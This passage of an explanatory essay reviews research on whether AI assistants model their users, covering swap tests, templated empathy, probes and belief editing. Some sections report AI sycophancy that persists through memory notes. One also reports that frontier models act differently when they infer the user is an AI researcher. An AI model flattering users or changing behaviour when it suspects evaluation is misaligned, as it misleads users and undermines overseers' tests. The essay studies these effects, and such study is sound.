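None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement in simulated conversations with a definite goal, such as solving a mathematics problem, editing a document or writing code. On school and university questions that a simulated user worked through with the model, GPT-4o scored 83.2 percent without the methods and between 82.6 and 83.4 percent with them. Llama scored 71.4 percent without them and slightly less with each of them.

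Results were better for emotional support. In simulated counselling conversations, both prompting methods raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on a ten-point scale, mostly because its replies showed more empathy and better listening. Llama improved less, and reinforcement learning lowered its rating for ethical conduct by 0.35 on one set of conversations and 0.40 on another.

Gong and colleagues tested whether users would notice the difference between a model and its modified versions. They asked 100 people to pick a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work, and discuss it for three rounds, ranking anonymous replies from the original model and the modified versions in each round. With four versions of GPT-4o, the average rank would be 2.5 if people had no preference. The perspective-taking version averaged 2.43 and the original 2.53. Differences at least that large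 would turn up by chance about half the time (p = 0.52), and the evidence of a difference among the Llama versions was even weaker (p = 0.94).

A larger study might find a small preference, and three rounds give a model little chance to get to know a user. The methods also aimed at a general skill, so they could have worked perfectly without giving the model any knowledge of the person it was talking to. A change that showed up in ratings of simulated conversations barely affected users' preferences. If people cannot notice modest differences in how well a system understands them, their satisfaction cannot measure those differences.

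### Help from the wrong person's profile

Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, ran an experiment that comes closer to the manager and her assistant. They asked 331 people with experience in marketing, design or product work to write a campaign for a fictional company selling laboratory-grown steak. Everyone worked with GPT-4o, but at random they got one of three versions:

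- A generic assistant knew about the company and nothing about the participant.
- A personalized assistant also had a profile of the participant, based on tests of personality, intelligence and creativity and on an interview of about ten questions.
- A "partially personalized" assistant had a profile of the same kind, but it described another participant.

The last version is a swap test. Comparing it with the generic assistant shows how much any detailed profile in the prompt helps, and comparing it with the personalized assistant shows how much more the right profile helps.

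| | Generic | Own profile | Another person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 114 | 101 |
| Gain in campaign quality over generic (ten-point scale) | – | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Felt the assistant was tailored to them | 72% | about 90% | about 90% |

Kelley and colleagues conclude that personalization helps a person and an AI build common ground. But in their swap test, about 95 percent of the improvement in quality remained when the profile belonged to someone else, which suggests that most of the improvement didn't depend on information about the particular person. The 0.03 difference between the right and swapped profiles is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty of roughly 0.2, so the right profile might still add something, but the experiment provides no evidence that it did.

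The study's main text gives a different impression, reporting a significant gain of 2.4 points with the right profile and a nonsignificant gain of 1.4 points with the wrong one. Those numbers come from a formula in which the benefit depends on how many marketing skills a person has, and they appear to describe someone with none. The participants had between 4 and 13 skills, and at their average of 7.5, the benefit of the right profile works out to about 0.7. Nor does the difference in significance show that the two effects differ, since the gap between 2.4 and 1.4 is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure.

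A stranger's profile may have helped by changing how the assistant worked. When given the user's own profile, the assistant delivered more finished material and asked fewer questions. Participants with either kind of profile sent two or three fewer messages, and the replies produced with the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable. The profiles were also very similar to one another, averaging 0.88 on a measure where 1 means identical. A marketing professional's profile probably leads a model to treat the user as a marketing professional, which would suit most people in the study. With more varied participants, the wrong profile might have been harmful.

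A language model assigned the quality scores. When 200 human professionals compared 100 of the campaigns, they slightly favoured those written with the personalized assistant over the generic one, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

People's impressions were even less informative than the quality scores. About nine in ten people thought the assistant was tailored to them, whether it used their own profile or a stranger's. Nearly three quarters thought the same of the generic assistant, which had only what they typed.

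### Why a generic description feels personal

The psychologist Bertram Forer published a classroom demonstration of this effect in 1949. He gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and a week later handed each of them what looked like an individual assessment. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average. They then learned that everyone had received the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. These included claims that the student had a great need to be liked, tended to be self-critical, and was outgoing at some times and reserved at others.

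Such statements are true of most people, and readers fill in the details from their own lives. A manager who reads that her engineer "sets high standards but worries about letting people down" will recognize the engineer, although the assistant that wrote the sentence may know nothing about that person. Forer's students were right to call the description accurate, but they mistook its accuracy for evidence that the test had revealed something about them.

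The demonstration would be a real test if each person had to pick their own description from two, one based on their own data and one based on the data of someone with a similar job and background. If someone is right only half the time, the descriptions contain nothing specific enough for them to recognise. Participants in the marketing experiment faced a harder version of this choice because each saw only one assistant.

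### Empathy from a template

Conversations can produce the same impression as Forer's sheet of paper. People usually rate emotional support written by language models above support written by humans. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), three language models and freelance writers with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. People who had not written the posts then rated the replies for empathy. The humans' replies averaged 3.71, and the models' averages were between 4.14 and 4.20, about 0.4 standard deviations higher.

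Gueorguieva and colleagues wanted to know what the models were doing differently. They defined ten tactics that a reader can identify in a text, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating a feeling or giving advice, and assigned each a letter so that a reply could be written as a string of letters. Suppose the manager confides that her engineer may leave, and an assistant answers, "I'm so sorry to hear that. Losing your best engineer before a launch would be hard, and it makes sense that you're worried. You could ask her what would make her stay." This reply contains an emotional expression (X), a paraphrase (P), a validation (V) and advice (A), so it is coded as XPVA.

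The researchers then searched for a pattern that fitted as many strings as possible. The template begins with an optional emotional expression, followed by any mixture of paraphrasing and validation, and perhaps some encouragement. Blocks of advice, information and paraphrasing then alternate with blocks of validation, encouragement and new ways of looking at the problem. The researchers counted how many replies fitted the template and how much of each fitting reply it covered. Because they had designed the template around their first set of replies, they checked it on a second set, in which newer models and ordinary Reddit users answered 1,000 posts.

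| Writers | Replies that fit the template | Share of a fitting reply it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First set: three models | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| First set: freelance writers | 40% | 82% |
| Second set: three newer models | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Second set: Reddit users | 6% | 90% |

A single template described most of what six different models wrote, though it is quite flexible. Seven of the ten tactics can appear in it, often in any order within a block, and it leaves out only questions, offers of help and stories about oneself. Reddit users told a story about themselves in 68 percent of their replies, and the models in the first set never did, which must account for part of the gap.

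This doesn't prove that the replies were impersonal. A paraphrase has to refer to what the person wrote, so two replies with the same letters can have entirely different contents. Gueorguieva and colleagues also didn't test whether people liked the replies because of the template, or how a model with memories of earlier conversations would write. But their results do show that a model can be rated highly for empathy while following much the same template for everybody and using only the message it is answering. The models in the first set also rarely asked questions, although asking would be the easiest way to find out what someone needs. At most 11 percent of any model's replies contained a question.

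An empathy rating could be evidence about an assistant's model of a user if researchers gave the same message from a manager to two copies of the assistant, one with her history and one with a similar manager's history. If she can't tell which reply came from the copy with her history, the empathy came from the message and a general formula for empathetic replies.

### When the assistant remembers what its user wants to hear

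An agent can also please people by agreeing with them. Gueorguieva and colleagues point to research in which training models to be warmer also made them more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to affirm what a user says whether or not it is true. In an assistant with memory, sycophancy can continue after the conversation ends. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this *persistent sycophancy* in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They built 1,600 tasks to measure it and ran them on two agent frameworks with sixteen models.

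In each task, the user makes a claim in one chat, and the agent may save a note about it. Only that note carries over to a second chat. When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it 68.1 percent of the time. When it hadn't, the figure was 35.6 percent, presumably because the models sometimes arrived at the same claim by themselves. In 38.8 percent of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. Newer models relied on the claims less often, but a saved note still more than doubled their rate.

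Agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they already found convincing, so the note may not have caused the whole difference. But strongly instructing agents not to save claims lowered the rate to that of runs with no note, which suggests that the notes do matter. Editing a stored note also worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. It lowered the rate from 36.3 to 30.3 percent in one framework and from 37.9 to 31.6 percent in the other.

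Suppose the manager says that her team doesn't mind working weekends. An accurate model of her would record this as her belief, since she may be wrong about her team. An assistant that records it as a fact has failed to separate a person's belief from the facts, which is the mistake the Sally test was designed to catch. She might never notice, because the assistant's plans will fit her own view of her team, and she will find the assistant perceptive. It will also pass any test that treats her report as the standard. Researchers could learn of the mistake by asking her engineer, who has to work on Saturday.

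Researchers can easily test for this error by choosing matters on which the manager is mistaken and asking the assistant separately what she believes and what is true. An assistant that understands her should answer both questions correctly, while one that just agrees with her will give her opinion as the answer to both.

### Which outcomes can count as evidence

An outcome is evidence about an assistant's user model when it depends on which person that model describes. The live swap test described earlier can measure this if two similar managers score the assistant's work instead of researchers scoring its forecasts. Each manager decides in advance how to score the work, then uses all three copies in random order without knowing which is which. The averages below are invented.

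| | No history | Own history | The other manager's history | Benefit of the right history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 6.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Assistant Y | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2 |

A company that compared only the first two columns would report the same success for both assistants, but only assistant Y has learned about these two managers and used what it learned. Averaging over both managers matters because one may be easier to please and one history may be more informative.

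The same comparison works for most outcomes, but each needs some further protection.

| Outcome | When it can count as evidence | Control it needs besides swapped histories |
|---|---|---|
| Finished or high-quality work | The best way to do the work differs between users | A check that a solution made for one user does worse for another |
| Smooth cooperation | The agent acts before the partner's intention is visible | Scoring only choices that the partner has not yet begun |
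| Feeling understood, or ratings of empathy | The user prefers the reply based on her own history | Blind side-by-side comparison, with the same message given to both copies |
| Agreement with the user | The agent also knows where she is mistaken | Separate questions about her beliefs and about the facts |
| Mentions of the user's goals or feelings | Only if they change what the agent does for the better | A measure of the resulting work |

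The assistant could pass these tests without an explicit model of the manager's mind. Riemer and colleagues observe that an agent can respond perfectly to a partner without such a model, and the program that did so well at Rock, Paper, Scissors had only a table of past results. A pass would show that the assistant holds some information about this manager in particular and acts on it.

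## Can a model of the user be found inside the system?

Behavioural tests can show that an assistant has information about a manager, but not what form that information takes or how the assistant uses it. Researchers with access to a language model's internal activity can look there for a model of the user. The language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, each list has about 4,000 numbers.

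A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from this activity. To build one for age, researchers run the model on many conversations with users whose ages they know and record the numbers at a fixed point, such as the end of the last message. They then fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts age from the numbers, and test it on new conversations. If the formula predicts age accurately, the activity contains easily readable information about age, though the model may not use it.

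In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B for a dashboard meant to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. The probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. This looked like good evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user.

### What the wording gives away

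GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played the users in those conversations, writing messages to reflect an assigned age, gender, education or status. A model playing a teenager might mention homework, for example, and a reader could guess the user's age from that detail without a language model.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that simple inputs, chosen in advance, can achieve without the model. The *ceiling* is the best score anyone could achieve from everything the model received. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's result becomes

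share of headroom recovered = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.6, the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, the probe has recovered half the headroom. If the floor were 0.6 instead, it would have recovered none. The formula works like a skill score, except that the best possible result is the ceiling instead of a perfect score. Headroom can be small because the simple inputs are already enough to predict the answer, or because even the full conversation is not enough.

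Garg calculated the floor for Chen and colleagues' conversations with a classifier that used only counts of words, word pairs and short character strings. The "reading" probes in the table used the model's activity after a prompt asking about the user. The "control" probes, which Chen and colleagues used to change the model's behaviour, used activity from the end of the user's message.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Wording alone (floor) | Reading probe | Control probe |
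|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe's accuracy was within the floor's statistical uncertainty, and every control probe's accuracy was below the floor. The user's messages alone gave floors of 91 to 98 percent. The published accuracies therefore cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user.

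They don't show that it lacks one either. A model that represented its user very accurately would have scored about the same, because there was almost no headroom. Small differences also look large relative to it. For gender, the probe's two-point lead is about a quarter of the headroom, even if a perfect score is possible.

All of a model's information about a new user comes from the text it has read, so a probe of the model's activity cannot reveal more about her than that text contains. A probe can beat word counts only if the model has worked something out from the text or added knowledge from its training. Some probes clearly do beat them. Other researchers had trained probes to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the probes were 97 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Garg's word counts, trained on the same number statements, scored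 49 percent on the translations, no better than guessing, because the new statements were worded differently.

Garg ran a similar test on the user conversations, training a word counter on those written by GPT-3.5 and testing it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. It was only 76 to 90 percent accurate. Garg concludes that part of the signal was the style of the model playing the user. That fits the results for age and status, but probably not those for gender. Even a word counter trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations was only 77 percent accurate on gender, so those conversations may have revealed less about it.

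Even a probe that scored well above the floor would be weak evidence that a model knows one particular person. Many people share the same age, gender, education and status, so two managers with the same background would get the same readings.

### What the model believes and what is true

If a probe says that a user is a woman and she is actually a man, the probe may have misread the model, or the model may have misread the user. Researchers therefore need to know what the model assumes as well as what is true. (A model's "belief" here just means the answer it treats as most likely, or the probabilities it gives to several answers.)

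In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) infer a model's *revealed belief* from the assumptions in its replies. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The paper proposes two tests for a candidate user model. The user model should agree with the AI model's revealed beliefs, and changing it should change the AI model's behaviour to match.

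The researchers trained a second language model, a decoder, to answer questions about the user from the first model's internal activity. In real conversations, the decoder's answers matched the first model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73 percent of the time, and the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time.

Revealed beliefs are hard to measure because asking about a belief can create it. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked well on the real conversations, and those worked only for gender and with the smaller of two models.

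Finding a mistaken belief inside a model can explain otherwise puzzling behaviour. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two additional models. One describes Opus's internal activity in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction.

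In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the user's mention of "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

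### Reading a belief and writing it back

The information a probe finds may have no effect on what the model does. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on user attributes. A model's activity might contain the manager's likely age, for instance, without age affecting its replies. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the replies change.

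*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reading and changing a model's beliefs about its user while keeping the model itself fixed.

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. These cover 13 traits, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the model's probabilities for each answer. These averages serve as its beliefs.
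2. A *read map* compresses the model's activity at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, called the user vector.
3. A second copy of the model gets a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A *write map* expands the user vector and adds it to this copy's activity.
4. Training adjusts the two maps until the second copy's answers match the beliefs from step 1.

If h is the first copy's activity, A is the read map, B is the write map and g is the second copy's activity, then

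user vector v = A × h

changed activity = g + B × v

The second copy gets all its information about this particular user from the 128 numbers. Probes could read the model's beliefs from these numbers almost as well as from the full activity, with scores within 4 percent of each other.

To change a belief, Holmov and colleagues average the user vectors separately for people the model classifies as men and as women, then write the difference between the two averages into the model's activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits switched 78 percent of the answers about the user. Ordinary steering, which uses the same difference computed from the full activity, switched 21 percent, and a random change of the same size switched 13 percent. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

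Part of the advantage is unsurprising, because the write map was trained to change answers to these questions and ordinary steering was not. The edits could also change a story's main character or which film was recommended, but Holmov and colleagues give only examples, not a success rate.

The edits were also imprecise. An edit switched its target trait 78 percent of the time, but it switched each of the other traits 37 percent of the time on average. The model may link traits together, as people do when they rely on stereotypes, or the method may not separate them well.

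This method doesn't use any facts about the real user. If the model represents the manager, a woman, as a man, the user vector will contain that error. The vector could help explain why an assistant treats her as it does, but a high score for reading the vector would not mean that the assistant understands her.

The vectors were all very similar, with only about 20 percent of the representation specific to the user, which suggests that much of a model's picture of a user is generic. Probes read the average vector as a European man with a middle income and no political leaning, though with low confidence on these traits. This profile is roughly the model's own version of a generic baseline. The three models also arranged users in similar ways, which fits the earlier suggestion that models may share stereotypes.

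Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial conversations transfer poorly to ordinary ones. Probes trained on messages in which users stated or strongly hinted at a trait scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but 0.39 to 0.43 on the model's beliefs about users in ordinary conversations. Probes trained on the model's beliefs in ordinary conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on new ordinary conversations. A probe that detects a manager's worry when she states it may therefore miss it when she only sounds worried.

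### Four requirements for using a belief

The flight-booking task from an earlier section allows a fuller test, because the simulated user's preferences are known and an ideal learner shows what an assistant should believe after each choice. The beliefs also concern one user's preferences, not a demographic group. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the task to test four requirements that become harder to meet:

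- the model **acts** like the ideal learner
- it **represents** the ideal learner's beliefs about the user
- it **uses** those beliefs when it recommends a flight
- it **computes** its recommendation from them in the right way

They compared the original Gemma model with the two fine-tuned versions from the earlier section.

| Test | Trained on the ideal learner's guesses | Trained on correct answers |
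|---|---|---|
| Acts: same recommendation as the ideal learner | 84% | 69% |
| Represents: distance of its beliefs from the ideal learner's (0 is identical) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Uses: right response when researchers change a belief | 77% | 52% |
| Computes: same recommendation as the ideal learner when a program chooses from its beliefs | 86% | 78% |

Acting like the ideal learner includes being unsure when the ideal learner is unsure. The model trained on the ideal learner's guesses had uncertainty that correlated with the ideal learner's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on correct answers.

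Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal representations to read the probability of each possible preference. These beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, but probes found none in the original model, which had read the same conversations. The wording of the conversations is therefore unlikely to explain this result, though it could explain what Chen and colleagues' probes found.

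But when the beliefs decoded with a probe were closer to the ideal learner's, the model's choices were not reliably closer to the ideal learner's choices. The probes alone could not show whether the beliefs affected the recommendations.

To test whether the models use their beliefs about the user, the researchers changed those beliefs. They averaged the model's activity over the 500 conversations in which the ideal learner was most confident that the user had a particular preference, such as for a low price. They then blended this average into the model's activity in other conversations. A model that uses the belief should change its recommendation exactly when the ideal learner would.

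The model trained on the ideal learner's guesses responded correctly 77 percent of the time. The model trained on correct answers did so 52 percent of the time, close to chance, although probes could read its beliefs fairly well. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the first model's recommendations. In that model's upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. Being able to read a belief at some point in a model evidently doesn't show that the model uses it there.

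Finally, a model should **compute** its choice by weighing each flight's value to every possible user by the probability of that user:

expected value of a flight = sum over possible users of (probability of the user × value of the flight to that user)

For example, if a model assigns an 80 percent probability to the user strongly disliking high prices (a weight of −1) and 20 percent to the user not caring (a weight of 0), it should use the weighted average, −0.8, as the weight on price. The researchers gave each model's decoded beliefs to an ordinary program that does this calculation exactly.

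Using beliefs read from the model trained on the ideal learner's guesses, the program did only two points better than that model. This suggests the model was already using the beliefs the probes could read about as well as possible, and that its remaining errors probably came mainly from wrong beliefs or from the probes' failure to read them fully. Using beliefs read from the model trained on correct answers, the program did nine points better than that model, so the model held information about the user that it didn't fully use.

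Exchanging beliefs between the models gave a similar result. When the model trained on correct answers received the other model's beliefs, its score on the test of changed beliefs rose from 52 to 61 percent. This was still well below 77 percent, so better beliefs closed only part of the gap.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model trained on the ideal learner's guesses meets the requirements to act and represent, and partly meets the other two. The model trained on correct answers meets only the first two, and less closely, while the original model meets none. The same pattern held for models built on Llama and Qwen. But the task has only four preferences, which never change, and the models have at most nine billion parameters. Nobody has an ideal learner that could calculate what an assistant should believe about a real manager after three months.

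One experiment also restricted which earlier text the model could draw on, to test whether it keeps a running picture of the user. The model's agreement with the ideal learner fell from 84 to 56 percent when it could only pass beliefs from one round to the next, and to 68 percent when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. Neither restriction reproduced the model's normal behavior, but the model seems to rely more on looking back over the whole conversation than on updating a stored belief.

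An assistant that works the same way may have no lasting internal picture of its manager. It would have to build one for each reply from the conversation and its memory. To inspect that picture, a researcher would need to test the model and its memory together.

### Recognising what someone wants without acting on it

A model may also fail to act on what it has inferred about a user's intent. Suppose the manager sends the assistant a launch plan and says she is proud to have finished it. She may want the assistant to recognise the achievement, but it responds with a list of improvements.

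Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. The messages came in pairs that ended in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message the sender first said they were proud of it, and in the other they first asked for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a probe on seven of eight ways of phrasing these openings and tested it on the eighth. The probe identified the intent perfectly in all six models tested, whereas predictions based on word counts scored 48 percent, about the same as guessing.

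Probes also did well when the sender never stated the intent. For example, a birthday present for the sender's mother suggests that the sender wants appreciation, while a portfolio piece suggests that they want scrutiny. Probes distinguished the two intents 87 to 95 percent of the time in the six models, compared with 65 percent for word counts.

The models' replies were less consistent. When someone wanted recognition, three of the six models left out unsolicited feedback only 57 to 65 percent of the time. The other three did so 82 to 93 percent of the time.

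Kwon then steered the three weaker models by adding a direction associated with wanting recognition to their activity, and they left out unwanted feedback 85 to 98 percent of the time. In the two models where Kwon also tried 48 random directions, none had as large an effect. Stating the sender's intent in one model's prompt worked nearly as well as steering (93 percent, against 98), but asking that model to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered its score from 65 to 45 percent.

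Steering also reduced feedback that people had asked for. Two models went from giving requested feedback about 80 percent of the time to about 10 percent, and the third went from 68 percent to 42. Kwon argues that the direction isn't simply a switch for feedback, because it is nearly unrelated to the direction that predicts whether a reply contains any. But steering acted almost like a switch in the first two models, so the experiment is only moderate evidence that they started acting on each sender's intent.

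In a separate test, people described a difficulty and wanted either support or a solution. Probes identified which they wanted 71 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for word counts, but steering the model worked no better than making a random change. Recognising a need is evidently not enough to make a model respond to it.

These intents came from invented messages by strangers, so the results don't show whether a model knows what one person usually wants. The models have at most 14 billion parameters (Kwon also found the intent in a 32-billion-parameter one), and current frontier models may act on such intents much more reliably. Unsolicited feedback also isn't always a failure, as Kwon acknowledges, because someone proud of a flawed launch plan may need to hear about the flaws.

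### What internal evidence adds

Internal tests can help explain a failure that behavioural tests have found. Suppose the manager wants a blunt refusal but the assistant drafts a gentle one. If the assistant's internal activity shows that it expects her to want a gentle refusal, it needs better evidence about her. If it has inferred that she wants a blunt one, more evidence may not help, and its maker needs to change how the assistant uses what it has inferred.

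Changing a belief inside the model can also be more specific than a swap test, which substitutes another manager's history and so changes everything the assistant knows about the manager at once. An edit could in principle remove only the assistant's belief that she fears losing her engineer, to see whether its advice about the schedule depends on that belief. Present methods may not be precise enough for this, since other traits also changed in Holmov and colleagues' experiment.

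Internal evidence could also reveal assumptions about the user that distort a test. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that some frontier models behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. The models may, for example, express less confidence about their own behaviour. Results from a researcher's own account may therefore not hold for a manager, especially because some agent software puts the user's email address in the model's prompt.

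Researchers using these methods still need facts about the person. To train a probe for a manager's worry about losing an engineer, they would need many examples in which they already knew whether a manager had that worry. They would have to get those labels from self-reports or behaviour, with the problems each involves. If they used the model's own answers as labels instead, they would be measuring only the model's beliefs.

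Outside researchers also can't examine the internal activity of most commercial assistants. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tries to infer what such a system retains about a user from its visible replies and actions. The paper distinguishes everything the system retains about the user from the part it assembles for a particular request, which may differ each time. A single reply may therefore reveal only a little of what the system retains.

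With access to the assistant's internals, researchers could add a probe to the live swap test. They would train the probe on other managers and freeze it before the test. Before each event, they would use it to read what each copy of the assistant believes the manager wants, and the manager would privately answer the same question. If the readings became more accurate only with her own history, the assistant would have formed a more accurate belief about her specifically. Researchers could then change that belief and check the assistant's next draft to see whether the belief affects what it writes for her.
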